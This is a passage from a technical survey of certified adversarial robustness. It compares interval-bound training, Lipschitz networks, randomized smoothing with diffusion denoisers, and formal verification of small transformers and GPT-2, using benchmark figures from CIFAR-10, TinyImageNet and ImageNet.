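| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider version | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider version | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

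At 2/255, better verifiers could still raise certified accuracy. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy but may be more robust, since one image in seven remains undecided. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN leaves few images undecided. It found counterexamples for more than a third of the test images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered, so a much higher certified accuracy would require a different network.

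Progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has been slow. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced a method that computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example, found that a plain interval-trained network already reached 35.3% certified accuracy when checked with a precise verifier. The competition's network reaches 35.49%, although its standard accuracy is almost nine points higher than the 48.51% that Melis and colleagues list for interval training. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 trials of each method on each benchmark to find its best combinations of standard and certified accuracy, and concluded that methods since the original interval training have brought only marginal improvements at 8/255. The gains are larger at 2/255, where certified accuracy has risen by about ten points.

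Researchers commonly choose settings such as the weight w by accuracy on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable, but when they chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse. If Kaulen tuned the competition's networks on the test images, the networks' reported figures are somewhat higher than they would be on new photographs.

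### What certification costs in accuracy

The best ordinary classifiers already exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2021. The competition's networks have standard accuracy at least 9 points lower at 2/255 and at least 37 points lower at 8/255. The loss at 8/255 is hard to accept for most uses, because a network that gives provable answers on about one image in three misclassifies more than two in five, even without an attack.

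Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy much less than certified training does. De Palma's adversarially trained networks, which have the same seven-layer design as his certified ones, have a standard accuracy of 88.23% at 2/255 and 78.16% at 8/255. Much larger networks do better still. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and others reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the certified accuracy of the competition's network. These figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. But developers who choose a network by its resistance to known attacks have little reason to choose a certified one.

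Several groups now try to transfer some of the advantage of adversarially trained networks to certifiable ones. Melis and colleagues train a teacher network adversarially, then train a second network, the student, of the same design to match the teacher's outputs while also reducing the interval loss. At 8/255, standard accuracy is 73.55% for the teacher and 53.69% for the student. The student's certified accuracy is 35.84%, about a third of a point higher than that of any other ReLU network in their comparison.

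Some of the loss in accuracy may be unavoidable. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that no classifier can be certified on every input, because some inputs are ambiguous and even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong. This limit applies to every classifier regardless of training method, so it can explain the gap between certified and adversarially trained networks only if AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples for the adversarially trained ones.

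### Networks that cannot magnify a change

The layer-by-layer bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet was useless because the network's layers weren't designed to keep it small. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. A network built entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

If each of a network's scores changes by at most the L∞ distance between two inputs, its predictions can be certified without a separate verifier. Within a ball of radius ε around an image, the correct label's score can fall by at most ε and any other label's score can rise by at most ε, so the prediction cannot change if the margin at the original image exceeds 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a margin above 0.063 is enough, and checking it takes one run of the network.

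The best-performing network of this type for L∞ changes is SortNet, which sorts lists of numbers where other networks apply ReLUs. If no number in a list changes by more than some amount, no entry in the sorted list does either. SortNet certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, well above any ReLU network, with a standard accuracy of 54.84%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. However, SortNet certifies only 56.94% at 2/255, and on TinyImageNet it certifies 18.18%, while the best ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues certifies 28.19%.

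Lipschitz bounds work best for L2 distance, as does randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a certified accuracy of 78.1% for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at the customary L2 radius of 0.141 (36/255). This is 12 points higher than the best competition network at an L∞ radius of 2/255, but the L2 requirement is different and in some respects easier. An L2 ball of radius 0.141 allows one colour value to change by 36 steps, but not all 3,072 values to change by two steps each, since that change has an L2 size of 0.43.

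### The limits of interval analysis

The slow progress raised the question of whether interval bounds can ever certify accurate networks. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that interval bounds fail even for three points on a line.

Take the points −2, 0 and 2, and require a positive output at the outer two and a negative output at 0. The network

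f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1

equals |x| − 1, so it is robust around all three points at every radius r below 1. Interval bounds prove this for the outer points. Around 0, however, they allow each ReLU to reach r at the same time and give f ≤ 2r − 1, which is negative only if r is below 0.5. Another network might do better, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any shape lets interval bounds certify all three points at every radius below 1.

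Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. They took points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels and showed that, with ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points (2/α is rounded up), interval bounds cannot certify all of them at radius α for any such network. At α = 0.1, 25 points are enough, even though the regions to be certified are far apart. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify all the points robustly, so the limit comes from the interval bounds.

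Mirman and colleagues offer these results as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy, but the results explain only part of it. The three-point theorem concerns a single network that must cover every radius up to the limit where the regions touch. An earlier result by Maximilian Baader and others guarantees that a suitable deep network exists for any fixed smaller radius, because networks with precise interval bounds can approximate any continuous function. The radii in use are far below the limit, since photographs from different classes usually differ by much more than 16/255 in some colour value. The one-hidden-layer theorem applies at small radii, but the CIFAR-10 networks have seven layers. Neither theorem covers a network trained with a mix of attacks and intervals and certified by branch and bound.

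### DeepMind's programme of 2019

DeepMind published the post *Towards Robust and Verified AI* in 2019, soon after its researchers introduced interval-bound training. The post described work on efficiently testing networks against specifications, training them to satisfy those specifications, and proving that they do. Local robustness was one example of a specification, and DeepMind wanted to move on to richer ones.

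By 2026 researchers had made progress on this for networks whose inputs and outputs are physical or otherwise meaningful quantities. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with networks that predict how to run an electricity grid at a given demand. The specification limits how far the prediction may violate the grid's physical constraints, such as the power balance at each node. Another benchmark includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and one of its requirements is that a larger input never leads to a smaller estimate.

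Specifications are harder to write for images. One benchmark avoids this difficulty by using a generator network that draws a picture from a distance and a few random numbers, and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the distance the generator received, so it describes what a picture shows without needing a test image. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, and it assumes that the generator draws the distance correctly.

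Specifications for real photographs have barely changed since 2019. The 2026 object-detection benchmark requires only that at least one of the detector's boxes still contains the same object after a small change to the image. Its proposers also replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier.

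## ImageNet classifiers and randomized smoothing

ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier usually takes each photograph as 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and deterministic methods scale poorly to the large networks that classify these images well. Researchers mostly use randomized smoothing to get certificates at this scale, because it requires no analysis of the network's weights. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it hardly changes the vote, even if the network is erratic on individual copies.

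### An inequality from privacy research

The idea came from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics from a database without exposing the people in it. It adds randomness to a computation A so that, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible results,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that limit how much one record can affect the published result (this ε is not a radius). The result reveals little about any one person because it would have been nearly as likely without that person's record.

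Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, observed that the differential privacy inequality also describes robustness if the image is treated as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, runs the rest of the network many times and averages the scores. The inequality limits how far each average can move when the image changes by a stated amount, so an average of E stays between (E − δ)/exp(ε) and exp(ε)·E + δ. If the top label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, a change of that size cannot alter the prediction.

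Any computation on a differentially private result preserves its privacy guarantee, so Lecuyer and colleagues had to analyse only the layers before the noise, and the rest of the network could be any size. They placed a small noisy network in front of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, and certified 60% of the test images at an L2 radius of 0.1. As far as they knew, these were the first certificates for a network of this size on ImageNet. Standard accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69%.

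### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise but replaced the privacy inequality with a direct calculation. They add the noise to the image itself. Each input value gets its own random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network, called the base network, is most likely to give to such a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues train the base network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs tends to fail on noisy ones. To certify one image, they then follow four steps:

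1. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound p_A on the candidate's true share of the vote, using a method that gives a wrong bound with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the candidate with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

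The first two steps use separate copies because a label that was the most common in the first sample partly by luck would have an inflated share in that sample.

The certified radius, in L2 distance, is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. All the rivals together get at most 1 − p_A of the vote. The procedure therefore sets p_B to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

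### Why the formula holds

Suppose the base network gives label A to 99% of the noisy copies of an image x, and an attacker then adds a change of L2 size r. The noisy copies now scatter around a different point. The proof uses only the 99% figure, so it must cover the worst case, which is the network that fits this figure but gives label A to the fewest noisy copies of the changed image.

That network gives some other label to 1% of the copies of x. The attacker gains most if this 1% lies as far as possible in the direction of the change, because the shift makes copies there much more common. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the change and gives label A to everything on the near side. Cohen and colleagues show this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests.

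For this network, only a copy's position along the direction of the change matters, so the problem has one dimension instead of 150,528. The boundary is 2.33σ away from x, since 99% of a Gaussian distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations. Moving the image towards it by r reduces label A's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

which reaches one half at r = 2.33σ, when the image sits exactly on the boundary. With more than two labels, the runner-up's share can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ) at the same time. The two shares are equal at the radius R in the formula above.

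The network with the flat boundary could be the base network, so no method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% share, the privacy inequality certifies a radius of about 0.28, well below the limit of 1.16 given by the 2019 formula.

Two other groups soon proved a more general result, which connects smoothing to the 1-Lipschitz networks of the previous section. If p(x) is a label's share of the vote at x, then σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) differs between two images by at most their L2 distance. Smoothing thus limits how much a change to the image can shift any network's vote, without restricting the network's layers.

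### What 100,000 votes can certify

With σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001, if the classifier assigns 99,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower bound on that class's true share is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.1.

If the base network assigns the candidate label to all 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power of 1/100,000, or 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 1.9. No image can get a larger certified radius at these settings, even if the base network returns the same label for every possible input and the true radius is infinite. Using ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 2.2.

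These radii are small for an image of this size. An L2 change of 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values moves each value by 1/√150,528 = 0.0026, or about 0.66 grey levels out of 255. A change of the same size could instead take one value from 0 to 255, or move 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Brightening a whole photograph by five grey levels, which few people would notice, is an L2 change of 7.6. The noise is much larger, with an L2 size of about 194 at σ = 0.5, roughly 170 times the certified radius in the example.

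Cohen and colleagues used a standard 50-layer network as the base and certified 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. PixelDP had reached 16% at radius 0.5. Random guessing would be correct on 0.1% of the images.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

The base network has to recognize objects under heavy noise, and training it to do so lowers its accuracy. In 2020 Hadi Salman and others proposed denoised smoothing, in which one network removes the noise and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The smoothing theorem makes no assumption about the base network, so it also applies to a denoiser and classifier combined. But their denoisers were weak, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

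Image generators already contained better denoisers. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Developers train it by adding Gaussian noise to photographs and having the model predict the noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found the diffusion step at which the noise matches σ, ran the model once from there and passed the cleaned image to a classifier. They used an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

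Carlini and colleagues tested why diffusion models beat earlier denoisers by training several on CIFAR-10, each on a different range of noise levels. They then used each model to denoise images with noise of σ = 0.5. An ordinary classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the images denoised by a model trained only at that noise level and 72.3% of those denoised by a model trained on the full range, so training on other noise levels apparently helps.

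Running the diffusion model once also worked better than the usual many steps, each of which adds a little fresh noise. The many-step images look sharper, but the model invents some of the details, and these mislead the classifier. A many-step method that adds no fresh noise avoids this problem. At σ = 1.0 it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

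Choosing σ still involves a trade-off. The table gives Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The second column follows from the formula for a unanimous vote.

| σ | Largest possible radius | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
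| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Researchers usually publish the best certified accuracy at each radius, so the results at different radii come from different classifiers. A developer has to choose one σ and accept the accuracy it gives at every radius.

The method is weaker at large radii. In Carlini and colleagues' own ImageNet comparison, an earlier method is slightly ahead at radius 1.5 (39.8% to 38.1%) and 2.0 (30.4% to 29.5%), and well ahead at 3.0 (23.4% to 13.1%), although they claim the best results up to radius 2. They suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very strong. The small number of copies probably also contributes. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 with 10,000 copies allows at most 3 votes (0.03%) for other labels, whereas 100,000 copies would allow about 100 (0.1%).

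### Results of 2025 and 2026

A diffusion model that denoises an image in a single step estimates the noise imperfectly, and the error remains in the cleaned image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for the noise for which this error most disrupts the classifier, then train the classifier on the resulting images. Their results are among the highest for ImageNet.

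| Method | Test images | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a noise-trained network, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, unchanged classifier, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard noise, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row covers only 100 images, so a figure of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran the older approach with a classifier trained on randomly noised and denoised images. It certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at 3.0, so the advantage is six or seven images at these radii and one image at radius 2.0.

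Other researchers try to escape the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. However, an attacker who changes the image might also change the chosen σ, and the theorem assumes a fixed σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ only has to be constant within the certified region. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice, and a second one to label the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up. On ImageNet they report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation per prediction.

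*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also returns to differential privacy, using it to track the total effect of many small denoising steps that each use the original image. At σ = 2.0, the best version produced a correct vote and a radius above zero for 32.0% of 250 ImageNet images, compared with 26.8% for a single denoising pass. At σ = 1.0, the single pass was slightly ahead. Shpilevskiy and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing can certify only small changes and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

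Denoising can lower performance more in other tasks than in classification. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) passed unaltered images through a diffusion denoiser and then into a general-purpose vision network. Strong denoising lowered performance by 14 to 33% in classification, outlining objects and image search, and by up to 57% in estimating distances. Weak denoising did not harm performance on unaltered images but gave little protection. One attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2% despite weak denoising. This does not contradict any smoothing certificate, because the attack could change every pixel value by 3 grey levels, an L2 change of up to 4.6.

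### The dimension barrier

An L∞ certificate would cover such changes. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give certificates for other distances, but Lecuyer and colleagues had already tried L∞ and found their bounds too loose to be practical. In 2020 three groups showed that the difficulty was fundamental.

A Gaussian L2 certificate implies an L∞ certificate, because an L∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an L2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of input values. For ImageNet √d is 388, so the L∞ radius is 388 times smaller than the L2 radius. Even an L2 radius of 3.0, the largest in the tables above, certifies changes of only up to 1.97 grey levels in each value.

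Changing the noise distribution does not help much. Suppose each of the 150,528 values, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets independent noise of any shape with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging all the values cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.5/388, or about a third of a grey level. An attacker who brightens the whole image by one grey level raises the average by three times that amount. A base network that uses only the average could therefore distinguish noisy copies of the two images almost every time. The certificate has to hold for every base network with the observed votes, including this one. The noise must be strong enough to hide the attacker's change even in the average, so its standard deviation has to grow in proportion to ε√d. With a 99% share of the vote and a radius of 8 grey levels, it would have to be about 1,330 grey levels, or five times the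 full range of brightness.

Aounon Kumar and others proved the limit for a large class of noise that is independent for each value, and showed that Gaussian noise does about as well as any other noise in that class. Avrim Blum and others proved that noise must be this strong on 99% of pixels even when it is correlated between them. Greg Yang and others proved that no certificate based only on vote shares can avoid the limit. These results leave open whether certificates that also use other information about the base network can avoid it.

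The barrier is less severe if high-resolution images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 224 × 224 photograph remains recognizable under noise that would ruin a 56 × 56 version. If the larger image is an enlargement of the smaller one, averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. This exactly offsets the fourfold growth in √d, and the L∞ radius stays the same. Real photographs tolerate more noise at higher resolution, but less than four times as much, since some of their detail appears only at high resolution.

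For small images and small radii, smoothing can compete with deterministic methods. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of Carlini and colleagues certifies 65.5% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, which covers every L∞ change of up to 2.3 grey levels. This nearly matches the competition's best network at 2/255, and the classifier's standard accuracy of 91.2% is almost eight points higher. However, Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on a much larger collection of photographs, and its certificates are probabilistic.

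### A certificate for the vote

A smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote of the base network's predictions over noisy copies of an image, whereas a verifier such as α,β-CROWN proves a property of the network itself. The base network may have adversarial examples extremely close to a certified image, and the certificate gives no guarantee for a single run of that network on the unaltered image.

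The certificate also describes the exact vote over all possible noise, which no program can compute for a large network. In practice, a program estimates the vote from a sample of noisy copies of the image and abstains if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues made predictions from 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The program abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

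An attacker can make the program abstain more often, even with changes inside the certified radius. In the example with σ = 0.5 and a 99% share, a change of size 1.0 is inside the radius but can reduce the share to 63%. With 100 copies and an error probability of 0.001, the program needs at least 67 votes to answer, so it would usually abstain. The certificate guarantees that the winner of the exact vote stays the same, but not that the program will answer.

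### Errors and running time

Randomized smoothing is not strictly sound, because an unlucky noise sample can yield a radius that is too large. With an error probability of 0.001 per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images could produce up to 50 wrong certificates on average. This probability concerns only the random draw of the noise. If the sample was not misleading, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including one designed by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. In the example with 99,000 votes, lowering the error probability to one in a million reduces the radius by only about 1%.

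Computation time is the larger burden. At 110 seconds per image, certifying all 50,000 test images would take one 2019 GPU about two months, which is why Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500. Diffusion denoisers make certification even slower. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image for denoising and classifying. If that is the time for one noisy copy, 10,000 copies of an image take about four hours.

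Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of this work with a formula. They approximate the network up to its last layer with a linear function near the image, calculate how the noise would spread through it, and draw samples from a simple distribution that approximates the resulting votes. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and a speed-up of up to 494 times on small devices, and they describe the guarantee as formal.

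That description is doubtful because the confidence bound accounts for the random draws from the approximate distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and at σ = 0.25 the noise on an ImageNet image has an L2 norm of about 97. Standard smoothing needs thousands of runs because it makes no assumption about how the network behaves that far from the image.

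## Language models: what can be certified about text

Certificates for images assume that two pictures that barely differ show the same thing, but this assumption fails for text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). Nothing lies between one token and another, so the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token, and this can reverse the meaning. "Do not take these tablets with alcohol" becomes the opposite advice when it loses one word. "Avoid drinking while you are on this medicine" gives the same advice as the original sentence but shares no words with it. A ball defined by the number of changed words therefore contains sentences that need a different answer and leaves out many that need the same one.

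A verifier could in principle run a model on every text up to a given length, since there are finitely many, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a 2026 paper on verifying language models, points out that any sound verifier that only observes a model's answers must, in the worst case, query it on every text in the domain. It concludes that practical verification needs domains whose structure a program can use, such as the set of sentences that fit a given pattern.

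It is also hard to specify what a language model's output should be. The model generates an answer one token at a time, computing each token from the prompt and the tokens already generated. A specification can require that the next token stay the same when the prompt changes slightly, but "Yes" and "Certainly" may begin equally good answers, and two answers that begin with the same word may later contradict each other. A requirement on the whole answer, such as that it contain no dangerous advice, needs a definition of dangerous advice. Developers often use another trained network to classify answers, and that network also makes mistakes.

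### Products inside the network

Nearly all language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector called its embedding (768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2). Embeddings are real numbers, so verifiers can draw a ball or a box around them. They then have to bound attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between tokens. For tokens i and j, an attention head computes a score

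aᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

where the network computes the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ, each of length d, from the current vectors of the two tokens. The softmax function turns the scores of token i into weights sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ)/(sum of exp(aᵢₘ) over all tokens m), which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the average of a third set of vectors vⱼ with these weights.

Both steps multiply quantities that depend on the input. A ReLU network becomes linear once a verifier has fixed the signs of its ReLU inputs, but a transformer still contains these products. For two numbers x and y between −1 and 1, the standard linear lower bounds on the product are

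xy ≥ x + y − 1 and xy ≥ −x − y − 1

If x and y both equal t, their product t² is never negative, but both lower bounds give −1 at t = 0. Splitting the range at zero solves this example, but the small GPT-2 has too many products to split each one. For a text of 100 tokens, each of the 12 heads in a layer computes 5,050 scores, and each score is a sum of 64 products. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose linear bounds for these sums with adjustable parameters, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slope for a ReLU.

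Attention weights sum to 1, which helps the verifier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens, whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that treats these ranges separately cannot prove that the head always attends most to the first token, because the ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so the first two sum to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the first is always larger by at least 0.2.

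### A small classifier behind a language model

The least ambitious approach leaves the language model out of the proof. The safeNLP benchmark, which Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and two others proposed for the verification competition, has two tasks. One is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which European law requires chatbots to disclose. The other concerns medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice.

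Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, turns each sentence into a vector, and a separate small network classifies points in a 30-dimensional space. Ladner and colleagues describe this classifier as having one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, which comes to about 4,200 parameters. To build a specification, the proposers took a sentence from the positive class and generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite whole sentences. They then embedded all the variants and took the smallest box containing them. The verifier must prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the positive class. The competition used 1,080 such boxes, with a limit of 20 seconds each.

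A proof of this kind covers every point in a 30-dimensional box, but its implications for sentences are less clear. *NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of the embedding space and the sentences they are meant to represent. The box has about a billion corners but was fitted around the embeddings of a limited set of variants, so most of it may correspond to no sentence. Other paraphrases may fall outside the box, and sentences from the other class may fall inside, in which case the specification requires the wrong answer for them.

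*ANTONIO* (2023) describes the program behind this method and several ways to improve the boxes. The program can shrink a box to exclude known sentences from the other class, group the variants into clusters and draw a box around each, or rotate the data before drawing a box. For example, if all the variants in a two-dimensional space lie within 0.05 of the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (2, 2), a box along the axes has an area of about 4, but one along the diagonal has an area of about 0.3. The smaller box is easier to verify and contains fewer points that do not correspond to any sentence.

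The proof also takes the embedding as given. Nobody has verified that Sentence-BERT places a new paraphrase inside the box, so the only way to find out is to run it on that paraphrase. Running the small classifier then takes almost no extra time and gives the label directly. The boxes are therefore more useful before deployment, when developers want to know whether a classifier gives the same label to a whole neighbourhood of sentences.

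### Transformers with two or three layers

The vision-transformer benchmark requires proofs about the transformer itself, although its inputs are photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. Zhang's team at Illinois trained two such models on CIFAR-10, one with two layers and four patches, the other with three layers and 16 patches. Both have three attention heads per layer and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

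The team also changed the architecture to make verification easier. Transformers normally rescale each vector by the spread of its own values, so they divide by a quantity that depends on the input. The team replaced this step with batch normalization, which divides by constants after training. The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered images correctly, a smaller share than the ReLU networks trained to be certifiable at radius 2/255.

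For each question, the verifier has 100 seconds to determine whether the label stays the same when every colour value can change by up to 1/255. The team removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example and images that simple bounds could easily prove. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the 200 questions unresolved, although these networks are about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-2 small.

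### Certificates for GPT-2

A verifier can prove something about a language model's response to actual rewordings by starting from a list of allowed replacements. If each of ten words has five synonyms, there are 6¹⁰ versions of the sentence, or about 60 million. The verifier avoids running the model on every version by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a region, then bounding the network's output over all the regions together. Verifiers based on zonotopes have certified small transformers this way for sentences in which every word may be replaced. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) introduces ARC-Tran, a method for GPT-type transformers that accepts arbitrary sets of changes, so the altered text can differ in length from the original.

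In 2026 Zhen Zhang, Yanliang Huang and their co-authors at the Technical University of Munich applied a set-based method to the small GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They represent a set of vectors by polynomials in shared variables, which keeps the products in attention exact as long as no normalization comes before them. In the example above, the verifier keeps t² as t² and finds its minimum of zero. As far as they know, nobody had previously reported verifying a model of this size from input to output.

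Zhen Zhang's group also studied single attention heads. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to a repeated word. The group wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to certify, for each head, that the token it attends to most stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes by up to ε. At ε = 0.0005 they certified one head for all 60 sentences and the other for only one sentence. At 0.001 they still certified the first head for 95% of the sentences, and at 0.002 certification failed for both heads.

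They acknowledge that results through several layers are less firmly supported. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the input and adds an error term for whatever the approximation misses. This term has a provable limit, but they used a tighter estimate from samples and doubled it for GPT-2 as a safety margin. They describe the results as sound, and a search over 450 combinations of samples and radii found no counterexample. But an estimate from samples can be too small, so these results are good evidence of robustness but do not prove it.

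The regions are also tiny. According to the group's own calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token substitution. Each region therefore contains no text except the original, and running the model once already gives the next token for that text. Such a certificate can help researchers check whether an explanation of an attention head depends on exact numbers, but it doesn't cover reworded prompts.

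Even this takes a lot of computation. For the medium GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while random sampling and attacks failed to break 90.9%. Memory is also a limit, as it was for VGG-16. Storing one linear bound for every neuron in a feed-forward layer of the small GPT-2 takes about 94 gigabytes for a text of 100 tokens. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread such matrices over several processors. This allows larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

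### When one synonym changes the prediction

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, built regions that contain other texts. For each word, they took synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and formed the convex hull of their embeddings, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. The region for a sentence combines the hulls of its words. They aimed to check the simpler networks that researchers train to replace parts of a model and make those parts interpretable. The verifier bounds the largest difference between the outputs of the original part and its replacement. They studied five open models with between 124 million and about 2 billion parameters.

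No verifier could carry these regions through a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff worked one layer at a time, enclosing the values that altered sentences produced at that layer. A proof about the layer covers this enclosure, which may omit values that the original region could produce there. The certified difference between the model and its replacement grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Further training with the verifier's bound in the loss reduced the certified difference by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2.

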